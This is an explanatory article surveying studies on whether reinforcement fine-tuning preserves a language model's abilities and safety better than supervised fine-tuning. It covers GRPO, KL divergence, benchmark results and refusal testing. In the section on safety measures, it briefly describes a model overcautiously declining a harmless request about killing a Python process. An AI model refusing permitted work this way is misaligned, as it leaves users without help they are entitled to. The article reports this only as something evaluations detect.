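# Does narrow reinforcement fine-tuning preserve a model's capabilities and safety better than supervised fine-tuning?

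## What do the two kinds of fine-tuning do to a model, and what can they damage?

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that already works. A developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, teaches it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and releases it. Someone with a narrower need, such as an insurer that wants incoming letters sorted by type of claim, then trains it a little more on that one job. This changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Because the model uses the same weights for everything else, including arithmetic, French and refusing to help build a bomb, training it to sort letters can impair those abilities. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of forgetting to 1989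 work on early neural networks.

The insurer can fine-tune the model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it supplies letters with the right answers, and the model learns to reproduce those answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), it supplies letters and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores answers. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Several recent studies report that RFT does less unintended damage to the model.

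### Training on given answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer y gives π(y|x), the probability that the model π responds to prompt x with y. The literature calls π a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning.

SFT raises this probability for an answer y* that someone has supplied. It does so by lowering a loss, the negative log-likelihood of that answer, averaged over all the examples:

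$$L_{SFT} = -\log \pi(y^*|x) = -\sum_t \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, each predicted from the prompt and the tokens before it. If the model gives the supplied answer a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6; at 50% it is 0.69, and at 100% it is zero. Every token contributes to the loss, including those that have no bearing on whether the answer is right. If the insurer's example answers are all a single curt word, the model also learns to be curt.

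The example answers used in SFT can come from another model instead of from people. Chen and colleagues tuned models of up to 8 billion weights, and for one version of SFT they took the answers from a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

### Training on graded attempts

Reinforcement learning starts from the answers the model itself produces. Its objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

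$$J_{RL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta \, KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward r over the model's own answers. In the studies most relevant here, the reward is verifiable, meaning an automatic check determines it, such as whether the final answer matches or a unit test passes. It is often 1 or 0. The second term is an optional penalty for moving away from π₀, the model before tuning. KL is a measure of distance explained below, and β sets the penalty's weight. Chen and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main runs. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) left the penalty out.

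A penalty of that size still allows large changes. Chen and colleagues explain that the policy that maximises the objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With β at 0.05, a correct answer gains a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million, over a wrong one, so the optimal policy almost never gives wrong answers. Answers with equal reward keep their original proportions to one another. If the grader passes both a courteous reply and a rude one, the optimal policy keeps the original mix of the two. Training computes the penalty only on the prompts it uses, so this result holds for claim letters but guarantees nothing about chemistry questions.

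Most of the studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. In one step, the system samples a group of answers to a single prompt (64 in the original work, five in the experiments of Chen and colleagues), and the grader scores each one. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

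Suppose the model sorts one letter five times and gets it right twice. The scores are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.2, and each wrong one about −0.8. If only one of the five were right, it would get +2 and the others −0.5 each. If all five are right, or all five wrong, every advantage is zero and, apart from the effect of the penalty, the model learns nothing from the letter. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) identifies a weakness of the method, which is that learning stalls when the sampled answers are too alike.

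Because each answer gets a single score, all its tokens share the same advantage, so rewarding a right answer also reinforces any clumsy reasoning that led to it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for that reason. GRPO also removes the incentive to move any token's probability beyond a set limit on the basis of one batch of answers. Chen and colleagues didn't need this limit because they updated the model immediately after each sampling round.

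Shenfeld and colleagues write the two methods in matching form, which makes the differences easy to see:

$$L_{SFT} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{examples}}\big(\log \pi(y|x)\big) \qquad L_{RL} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big(A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y|x)\big)$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes its answers from a dataset and trains the model to make all of them more likely, giving each equal weight. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model itself and makes some more likely and others less likely, depending on their advantage, A.

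### Where the answers come from

On-policy data are answers sampled from the current model. Answers from any other source are off-policy, including those the same model gave before training began, because the updates since then have changed it.

In practice, training can be on-policy to different degrees. Chen and colleagues ran SFT on answers from the larger model and also on answers from the model being tuned. In one version, that model wrote five answers to each prompt before training, and they kept the correct ones. In another, it wrote new answers at the start of each epoch, or pass through the training prompts. GRPO samples new answers at every step. Lambert notes that even reinforcement learning tends to be slightly off-policy, because large systems generate answers on one set of machines and update the weights on another, so the copy that writes the answers is slightly out of date.

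On-policy training can strengthen only what the model already does occasionally. If the right category for a letter turns up once in a million attempts, five samples will almost never contain it, and the grader will have nothing to reward. SFT can teach an answer that the model would never have produced on its own.

### How far a model has moved

KL divergence puts a number on the difference between two probability distributions over the same set of answers:

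$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The value is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes it.

Take a letter with only two possible replies, "motor" and "household". Before tuning the model gives each half the time; afterwards it says "motor" 99% of the time. Measured from the initial model, the divergence is

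KL(initial‖trained) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats.

Measured from the trained model, it is

KL(trained‖initial) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats.

If the probability of "household" fell to zero, KL(initial‖trained) would become infinite, while KL(trained‖initial) would rise only to 0.69. If tuning instead moved the model from a 99–1 split to an even one, the values of 1.61 and 0.64 would swap. KL(initial‖trained) is therefore large when tuning has removed something the model used to do, and KL(trained‖initial) is large when the model now often does something it almost never did before.

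Reinforcement learning usually penalises KL(trained‖initial). Shenfeld and colleagues relate forgetting to how far a model has moved, measured by KL(initial‖trained), so figures from different papers may not be comparable. The training objectives also correspond to different directions of KL. Chen and colleagues show that minimising the SFT loss amounts to minimising KL(target‖model), where the target is the distribution that the example answers come from. Maximising the penalised reward amounts to minimising KL(model‖target), where the target is the reweighted policy described above.

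The sum over every possible answer has too many terms to compute, so researchers estimate it from samples. They also have to choose the prompts, and a divergence measured on claim letters does not directly measure any change in the model's chemistry ability.

### What the studies measure

The gain is the rise in accuracy on the trained task, in percentage points. When *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO took its model from 46.8% to 51.7% on a mathematics test, the gain is 4.9. The drop is the average loss of accuracy on a set of other tasks:

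$$\text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \big(\text{accuracy before}_j - \text{accuracy after}_j\big)$$

A negative drop means that the other tasks improved on average.

Chen and colleagues tested each tuned model on five tasks it had not trained on, two of them safety tests. An average over the five can hide a large loss on one. A model that lost 20 points on one task and nothing on the others would show an average drop of only 4 points. Small drops may also be noise. Lambert reports, from work on the open model Olmo 3, that most evaluations vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points even when the set-up stays the same.

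The same few benchmarks recur in study after study. For general ability:

- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional examinations. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) assembled 15,908 of them.
- IFEval, by Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tests obedience to instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words.
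- MATH consists of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) scores them by exact match of the final answer.
- HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), sets 164 hand-written programming problems and runs unit tests on the solutions.

Some studies add Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Several of these tests are easy for the strongest current models, but they are still useful here because the experiments mostly tune small open models, and what matters is how much each model changes from its own starting point.

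Caution has to be measured separately. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The harmfulness rate is the share of its answers that a classifier, usually another language model, judges harmful. Neither rate can be calculated from the other, since a model that answers a request for a bomb recipe with gibberish has neither refused nor done harm. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a harmless request. Asked "How to kill a Python process?", a model may explain the command or decline to discuss violence. Both replies are harmless, so only a check for refusals will show that a model that declines is overcautious.

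Two test sets supply most of the requests. WildJailbreak contains prompts that use tricks to get past a model's safeguards. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes its test portion as 2,000 harmful prompts of this sort and 210 harmless ones. A better model refuses more of the harmful prompts and fewer of the harmless ones. WildGuardTest mixes plain and disguised requests, both harmful and harmless. Rao and colleagues built its 1,725 prompt-response pairs to test classifiers, but others now give the prompts to new models and have a classifier judge the replies. The evaluation suite *aiXamine* (2025), for example, does this with 574 of the harmful prompts.

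The judge affects the score. Rao and colleagues compared ways of detecting refusals by F1, a measure out of 100 that combines misses and false alarms. A keyword list scored 71.0, their own classifier 92.8 and a prompted GPT-4 98.1. People also disagree, and more about harm than about refusal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the three annotators of WildGuardTest scored 0.72 on whether a reply was a refusal and 0.50 on whether it was harmful. Definitions of harm also vary. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, had GPT-4 rate replies to 330 harmful instructions from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s in their harmfulness rate. A looser threshold would give higher figures for the same replies.

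### Tuning a model on someone else's machines

Many customers never have access to the weights of the model they tune. Qi and colleagues describe OpenAI's 2023 fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which the customer uploaded example conversations and could set only the number of training epochs. OpenAI ran the training on its own machines, kept the weights, and gave the customer an address for querying the tuned model. In a hosted service for reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer uploads prompts and a grader instead of finished answers, and the vendor runs the cycle of sampling, scoring and updating.

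The insurer's grader might return 1 when the category is correct and 0 when it is not. It gives the same score whether the reply is courteous or abusive, and it never scores replies to questions about medication or requests for help with fraud. But the insurer is responsible for how the model handles those cases once the public can type anything to it on a web page. Qi and colleagues imagine a chatbot fine-tuned to teach high-school students, whose makers trust the original safeguards and don't check whether they survived the fine-tuning. If the safeguards have weakened, the students may be harmed and the makers may face legal liability. The vendor also has a stake, because its service produces the harmful text.

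An early reason to worry about reinforcement learning came from InstructGPT, a 2022 model that OpenAI tuned to human preferences. Its scores on public language benchmarks fell during training, and OpenAI mixed ordinary next-word training back in to repair them, as Lambert recounts. The reward came from a learned model of human preferences and covered a wide range of requests, so the case differs considerably from tuning on a narrow task with an automatic check. The question of damage became pressing for hosted tuning when Qi and colleagues found that supervised tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, even when customers have no bad intentions.

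## Does reinforcement tuning forget less in direct comparisons?

Three research groups compared the two methods directly at about the same time, and all three found that the models tuned by reinforcement kept more of their earlier abilities. Their experimental designs were quite different, though, and some provide stronger evidence than others.

The main difficulty is that results depend on settings the researcher picks, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the batch size (how many examples go into one update). A model tuned at a very low learning rate learns and forgets almost nothing, while one tuned at a very high rate may master the new task and lose much else. If one method is run with cautious settings and the other with aggressive ones, the first will look safer whatever the merits of the methods.

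### The best of many runs

Shenfeld and colleagues handled this by training dozens of models and comparing the best results each method reached. They tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion weights, separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use, in which the model must write the correct call to an external program. Both methods used the same prompts. In GRPO, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

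SFT needs worked answers, but the mathematics dataset contained only final results, so the researchers asked DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, each question up to 16 times and kept one answer that ended in the right result. This produced a usable example for 96% of the questions. They used GPT-4o to generate the chemistry answers in the same way, and it got every question right at least once.

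For SFT they listed five learning rates, four batch sizes, two learning-rate schedules, and one or two epochs, which makes 80 possible combinations. Their list for GRPO allows ten. They scored every resulting model on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks: MMLU, IFEval, HumanEval, HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular falsehoods) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to).

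Shenfeld and colleagues then plotted each model on a chart, with accuracy on the new task on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the old benchmarks on the vertical axis. Suppose one SFT run scores 60% on the new task and 55% on the old benchmarks, a second scores 65% and 53%, and a third scores 62% and 50%. The second run beats the third on both measures, but no run beats the first or second on both, so those two form the Pareto frontier. For each method, they kept the runs within two percentage points of the frontier and fitted a smooth curve through them. At any given accuracy on the new task, the vertical distance between the curves is the accuracy on the old benchmarks lost by choosing SFT over RL.

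As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss on the old benchmarks. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept some of their old abilities while new-task accuracy was modest, then deteriorated quickly as it approached the highest levels. Shenfeld and colleagues present these results as curves, without a table, so the exact size of the gap is hard to report.

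This is the fairest design among the early comparisons. Picking the best of many noisy runs tends to make the method with more runs look better, which here was SFT. But the frontier represents a developer who measures old abilities and chooses a model accordingly. An insurer that checked only how well its model sorts letters would pick the rightmost point, where the SFT curve is steepest. The lowest SFT learning rate tried was also 10⁻⁵, so the curves don't show what gentler settings would have done.

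Using a larger model didn't prevent the forgetting. The group repeated the SFT runs on the chemistry task with 7-billion-weight and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen 2.5. The larger models started with higher scores on the old benchmarks, but they still lost a substantial part of those scores when trained to high accuracy in chemistry.

The benchmark scores in these comparisons can fall for shallow reasons. A model that has learned a new answer format may still know the answer to an MMLU question but give it in a form the scoring program can't read. To test for deeper change, Shenfeld and colleagues fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to the original model and to tuned models with similar accuracy on the new task. They then compared the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each input. Their measure is close to 1 when two models place the same paragraphs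 near one another. The GRPO model scored 0.94 against the original and the SFT model 0.56, so SFT had changed how the model represents ordinary text unrelated to the task. This is evidence that more than the answer format had changed, though it doesn't prove that the model had lost knowledge.

The same group also compared the two methods on OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion weights that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. In a simulator, they tuned it to pick up a can and then checked whether it could still open and close drawers. For SFT, they recorded ten successful attempts by another robot model, RT-1, with the can at each of 100 grid positions. For reinforcement, they used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO. In each round, OpenVLA made five attempts per position and received a reward only for success. Reinforcement again preserved the old skill better.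 The test covered only one new skill and one family of old ones, but it suggests that the effect isn't limited to text.

### Gains and drops, task by task

Chen and colleagues covered more models and published the numbers. They tuned Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 7B on each of three tasks: IFEval-style instructions, MMLU questions and Countdown puzzles. Each training set had between 10,000 and 13,000 prompts. All the SFT answers passed the check used as GRPO's reward. These are the results for the two larger models, in percentage points.

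| Model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

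GRPO caused much less forgetting than SFT in these comparisons. The drops with SFT range from 5.6 to 38.5 points, while only one drop with GRPO exceeds a quarter of a point, at 3.4 points. The contrast is clearest in the MMLU row for Llama, where GRPO taught the model more than SFT did, with no measurable loss elsewhere. In that row, SFT lost more than three points elsewhere for every point it gained.

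The gains are less one-sided. SFT produced the larger gain in three of the six rows, including both IFEval rows, where it was about seven points ahead. GRPO's clear advantage was on Countdown, where it gained more than twice as much. So the table doesn't always compare equally skilled models, and SFT's extra learning may explain part of its drop in the IFEval rows. For Llama, SFT gained 6.8 points more than GRPO but dropped 24.4 points more, which would be a large loss for the extra gain. For Qwen, it gained 7.2 points more and dropped 5.4 points more, which a developer who cared mostly about instruction following might reasonably accept.

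The two smaller models behaved the same way. After SFT on the larger model's answers, Llama 3.2 1B lost between 24.2 and 28.9 points on other tasks, depending on what it had trained on, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost between 6.2 and 29.5. Neither lost more than 1.6 points after GRPO.

Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on correct answers that each model had written itself before training, but this didn't reliably reduce the drop. It should have removed most of the harm that SFT might do by forcing a different model's style on the one being tuned. Of the six cases on the small models, the drop was smaller in three and larger in three. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points after training on its own MMLU answers and 28.9 after training on the 70-billion-weight model's.

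The researchers also tested the models on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests closer to ordinary use, on which an automatic judge compares each reply with one from GPT-4. Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of these comparisons before tuning and between 41.2% and 43.1% after GRPO, depending on the training task. After SFT on IFEval, MMLU and Countdown, it won 23.5%, 11.6% and 0.0%, respectively. Qwen 2.5 7B started at 36.5% and stayed above 34% after GRPO, but fell to 22.5%, 19.9% and 0.4% after SFT on the same three tasks.

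The model with a win rate of zero had held passable conversations at most a few thousand updates earlier. It is more likely to be treating every request as a Countdown puzzle than to have lost its English. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) recorded a failure of this kind in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They used SFT to teach three small models to estimate the nutritional content of meals from 40,000 English descriptions. Every prompt told the model to flag any input that wasn't about food. Qwen3-8B flagged 99.6% of such inputs before tuning and 10.7% afterwards, and one of the tuned models responded to "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. When meals were described in other languages, the three models replied in the right language 77.3% of the time on average before tuning and 1.9% afterwards. A business could easily miss these failures, because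 the models had improved a great deal on English descriptions of meals.

The weak point in Chen and colleagues' work is the choice of settings. They list one learning rate for the two small models and a lower one for the two larger ones, and they trained for two epochs. When they cut the learning rate tenfold for SFT on the models' own answers, the model forgot less but fell short of its earlier accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs. They took this as evidence of a real trade-off, but their search was much less thorough than the one behind Shenfeld and colleagues' frontiers.

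### Seven tasks in a row

Both of these studies tuned a model once. In practice, a business may tune the same model repeatedly as its needs change, and each round can damage what earlier rounds taught. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images and text, on seven question-answering tasks in sequence, without returning to earlier ones. The SFT version learned the reference answers. The GRPO version received 90% of its reward for a correct answer and 10% for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

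These are the accuracies, in per cent, before any tuning and after the whole sequence:

| Task, in training order | Before tuning | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 90.5 | 76.1 | 93.0 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 62.8 | 55.8 | 74.8 |
| VizWiz (photographs taken by blind people) | 45.5 | 46.8 | 51.8 |
| GQA (everyday scenes) | 47.2 | 58.5 | 65.9 |
| Geometry3K (geometry problems) | 37.7 | 20.2 | 38.4 |
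| PathVQA (medical pathology images) | 21.8 | 62.2 | 41.3 |
| Super-CLEVR (computer-generated scenes) | 41.1 | 58.2 | 54.2 |
| Average | 49.5 | 54.0 | 60.0 |

Lai and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop from the model's best accuracy on each task to its final accuracy. The average drop was 10.4 points for the SFT model and 2.3 for the GRPO model. On ScienceQA, for example, SFT brought the model to 95.2%, but six further rounds of training lowered it to 76.1%, well below its starting accuracy. The GRPO model peaked at 95.6% and finished at 93.0%.

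The measure is flawed because a model can't forget what it never learned. SFT finished ahead on the last two tasks, with a 21-point margin on PathVQA. Pathology was the model's weakest subject at the start, and SFT could supply correct answers that the model seldom produced by itself. Some of GRPO's stability therefore comes from learning less, but not all of it, because GRPO finished ahead on the other five tasks and on the overall average.

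On geometry, the SFT model ended far below its starting point, even though it had trained on the task. So did a model that Lai and colleagues tuned by SFT on all seven tasks at once, which scored 18.1%. Forgetting between rounds can't explain the second result. When they used GRPO to train a model to answer directly, without reasoning first, it also scored low, at 23.8%. So some of the gap between the methods on geometry probably comes from reasoning before answering, which the ordinary GRPO model had practised.

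General abilities followed the same pattern as the trained tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the original model scored 47.5% when asked to reason first. After the seven rounds, the SFT model scored 30.6% and the GRPO model 48.3%. SFT on all seven tasks at once gave 33.2%, so most of this loss would have occurred even if the tasks hadn't been trained one after another. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, the scores were 52.1% before tuning, 40.1% after SFT and 54.2% after GRPO. The GRPO model also did slightly better on POPE, which checks whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture.

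Lai and colleagues got worse results with another reinforcement algorithm, ReMax, which judges each sampled answer against the model's single most predictable answer instead of against a group. The ReMax model scored 35.4% on MMLU-Pro when it reasoned first, a loss of 12.1 points, though it lost nothing when it answered directly. Its final average over the seven tasks was 53.9%, no better than SFT's. When the researchers removed the penalty for moving away from the original model, the average on the trained tasks barely changed, but the later rounds became unstable, and they had to restart them several times from earlier versions of the model. The resulting model lost 12.4 points on POPE when it reasoned first. The claim that reinforcement forgets less is therefore safer for GRPO with a penalty than for reinforcement in general, at least over long sequences.

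The group repeated the experiment in several variations, and the result held up:

- On a sequence of three of the tasks, the average loss from the peak was 4.4 points for SFT and 0.4 for GRPO with a 3-billion-weight model. With an 8-billion-weight model it was 7.1 and 0.2.
- With GRPO, reversing the order of the three tasks changed the loss by at most 0.2 points.
- With a text-only model and two tasks, school mathematics and medical licensing questions, SFT lost 10.4 or 8.7 points depending on the order, and GRPO lost 1.8 or 1.2.
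- Experience replay is a standard remedy for forgetting that mixes old examples into the new training data. With a 25% share of old examples, it cut SFT's loss on the smaller model from 4.4 points to 2.8, which was still well above GRPO's.

All of these runs used one setting per method, with an SFT learning rate ten times the reinforcement rate. That difference favours the result Lai and colleagues found, and they didn't test how much of the gap would remain at a smaller SFT rate.

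### Later checks

Two papers that mainly address other questions have since added evidence. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement tuning to instructions that no simple program can check. A language model turns each prompt into a checklist of requirements, a second model, GPT-OSS-20B, marks which ones an answer satisfies, and the reward is the share satisfied. The group trained Cohere's Command R7B this way for 500 steps on instruction-following prompts. An appendix compares this with SFT on answers to such prompts from GPT-OSS-120B.

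| | Before tuning | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 73.89 | 81.93 | 84.20 |
| MATH500 | 87.60 | 83.60 | 89.60 |
| AIME 2024 | 35.67 | 31.83 | 39.33 |

The training data contained no mathematics for either method. SFT lowered the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, by four points (20 problems), while GRPO raised it by two points. The AIME results are weak evidence because that competition has only 30 questions, so a four-point change is about one question.

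GRPO also improved the new skill more than SFT did, so learning less can't explain its better retention. The comparison also extends the finding to rewards from a fallible model used as the grader. When Dash and colleagues replaced that grader with an exact rule-based check, IFEval rose further, to 88.92, and the mathematics scores stayed close to where they had started. One weakness is that they tried several learning rates for reinforcement and reported the best run, while the appendix gives no learning rate for the SFT run.

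Tang and colleagues collected 11 models that other developers had tuned by reinforcement and released, and compared each with the model it was tuned from. On IFEval the average change was −0.22 points, and individual changes ranged from −3.51 to +6.47. Their SFT models lost far more on the same test. On average, eight tuned for mathematics fell from 71.3% to 52.7%, and eight tuned for coding fell from 75.0% to 45.1%.

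The contrast is real, but the two groups started from different kinds of models. The SFT models started from ordinary instruction-following models. The reinforcement models started from small distilled versions of DeepSeek R1, which scored only 36.8% or 58.8% on IFEval, so their scores had less room to fall. Distillation is itself a form of SFT and may already have done much of the damage. The average also hides a difference by model size. All three of the 7-billion-weight reinforcement models got worse, by 2.4 points on average, while the eight smaller ones improved by an average of 0.6, largely because of one model. A loss of 2.4 points is about 13 of IFEval's 541 prompts, which is small compared with the loss from SFT.

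### What the comparisons have in common

The four groups that trained models both ways themselves (Shenfeld, Chen, Lai and Dash, each with colleagues) all used open models with at most 8 billion weights. The larger Qwen models in the chemistry experiment were trained only with SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know how the effect behaves in the largest models, and Chen and colleagues say that testing larger models and datasets was beyond their computing budget.

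The runs were also short, most lasting one or two passes through the training prompts or, for Dash and colleagues, 500 steps. Reinforcement takes a lot of compute because the model has to write many answers for each update. Shenfeld and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each prompt, and they note that they could not easily train a language model this way until it stopped improving. A run that stops early has had less time to do harm. The seven-task sequence of Lai and colleagues is the best evidence here that GRPO's stability lasts, but other forms of reinforcement began to do worse in the same experiment.

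The main SFT runs on language models trained on answers from a stronger model (DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B or GPT-OSS-120B), except in the work of Lai and colleagues, who used the datasets' reference answers. Using a stronger model's answers is common practice, but it means these experiments test SFT on one kind of data. The choice of teacher can also matter a good deal. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the SFT answers came from Qwen3-32B, and Gemma-3-12B forgot across a much broader range of tests than Qwen3-14B, a smaller relative of the teacher. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside the training domain, the Qwen model tuned by SFT outscored the models tuned by reinforcement. An insurer whose example answers come from its own claims handlers would be training on a different kind of data again.

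The choice of SFT settings may matter most. Only Shenfeld and colleagues searched widely among them, and they didn't try a learning rate below 10⁻⁵ on the language models. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran the MMLU experiment on Llama 3.1 8B that had shown the 38.5-point drop. With settings as close as they could get to the original, they saw a similar pattern of heavy forgetting. With a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size, SFT matched GRPO's gain on MMLU with essentially no loss elsewhere.

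## Why would training on a model's own answers preserve what it knew?

Most explanations of the gap begin with where the training answers come from, and a small example shows why that could matter. An insurer's model classifies a letter about a car that knocked down a garden wall, and the grader accepts either "motor" (answer A) or "household" (answer B). Before tuning, the model gives A with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.6. Tuning could make it always right on this letter in many ways, some of which would change the model much more than others.

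| | A | B | Wrong | KL(trained‖initial), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Right answers scaled up in proportion | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

Scaling up in proportion makes A and B each 2.5 times as likely, so the divergence is ln 2.5. If the claims handlers who wrote the example answers always chose "household", a model that imitates them perfectly makes B ten times as likely, at a cost of ln 10. For any model that is always right, the divergence is a sum:

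$$KL(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{initial}) = -\ln(\text{initial chance of being right}) + KL(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{initial, right answers only})$$

Learning to answer correctly shifts the model by 0.92 nats here, whichever correct answers it settles on. Always answering B shifts it by a further 1.39 nats. That extra shift doesn't benefit the insurer, because its grader accepts A equally.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement with a reward of 1 or 0 ends at whichever of these solutions is closest to the original model. In each round the model samples answers, and only the right ones affect the update. They appear in the proportions in which the model already produces them, so fitting the model to them raises the probabilities of A and B together. The proof requires the family of models that training can reach to have a particular mathematical structure.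 Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally lack it, and they offer the theorem as a reason why training tends toward the closest solution.

In a related model, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* finds that reinforcement learning with no penalty for moving away from the initial model eventually collapses onto whichever valid option started out most likely. The proof gives a different result because it refits the model completely to its right answers in each round. Real training takes many small steps, and A gains faster because the model samples it three times as often as B. In the letter example, the model would end up always answering A, at 1.20 nats, which is worse than the ideal 0.92 but much closer to it than the 2.30 of always answering B.

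The experiments mostly measure the distance in the other direction, as KL(initial‖trained). This divergence is infinite if the trained model gives zero probability to any answer the initial model sometimes gave. To keep it finite, suppose that both tuned models keep a 1% chance of a wrong answer, and that the one trained on "household" also keeps a 1% chance of A. The distances are then 2.09 nats for the proportional solution and 3.25 for imitation. The proportional solution is still closer to the initial model, although a large part of both distances now comes from giving up wrong answers, which the insurer wanted.

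### The forgetting law

Shenfeld and colleagues' main empirical finding is that a model's divergence on the new task, such as claim letters, is related to how much performance it loses on old tasks, such as chemistry questions. They propose a law under which this loss depends on KL(initial‖trained), measured only on prompts from the new task. If the law holds, a developer can estimate the damage without knowing which old abilities to test.

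Checking this needs hundreds of training runs, which would be expensive with language models, so the experiment used a miniature version built from two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). In the digit task, ParityMNIST, the network has to name a digit, and any digit of the right parity counts as correct. For a picture of a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all pass. The task resembles language tasks in the way that matters here, because many different patterns of answering score equally well.

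They first trained a small three-layer network on 500 images from each set. They chose each digit's training label at random from the digits with the same parity, so the network learned to spread its answers. They then tuned it on the digits alone and measured its accuracy on clothing. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, equivalent to always answering B. Another labelled each even digit 0 or 4 at random, and each odd digit 1 or 5. The reinforcement versions used GRPO to reward correct parity, with and without a KL penalty. Each method produced about 500 results across 15 learning rates, counting models saved partway through training.

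When the researchers plotted the loss on clothing against the divergence on digits, results from all the methods fell on one curve. A quadratic fit gave an R² of 0.96, so the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The two SFT labellings gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but both lay on that curve.

Other candidate predictors did worse. The total difference in output probabilities reached an R² of 0.80, changes in the network's internal activations about 0.5, and changes in its weights between 0.34 and 0.58. KL(trained‖initial) reached 0.93, only 0.03 below KL(initial‖trained). That gap is weak evidence for preferring one direction to the other, though Shenfeld and colleagues treat KL(initial‖trained) as clearly the best predictor.

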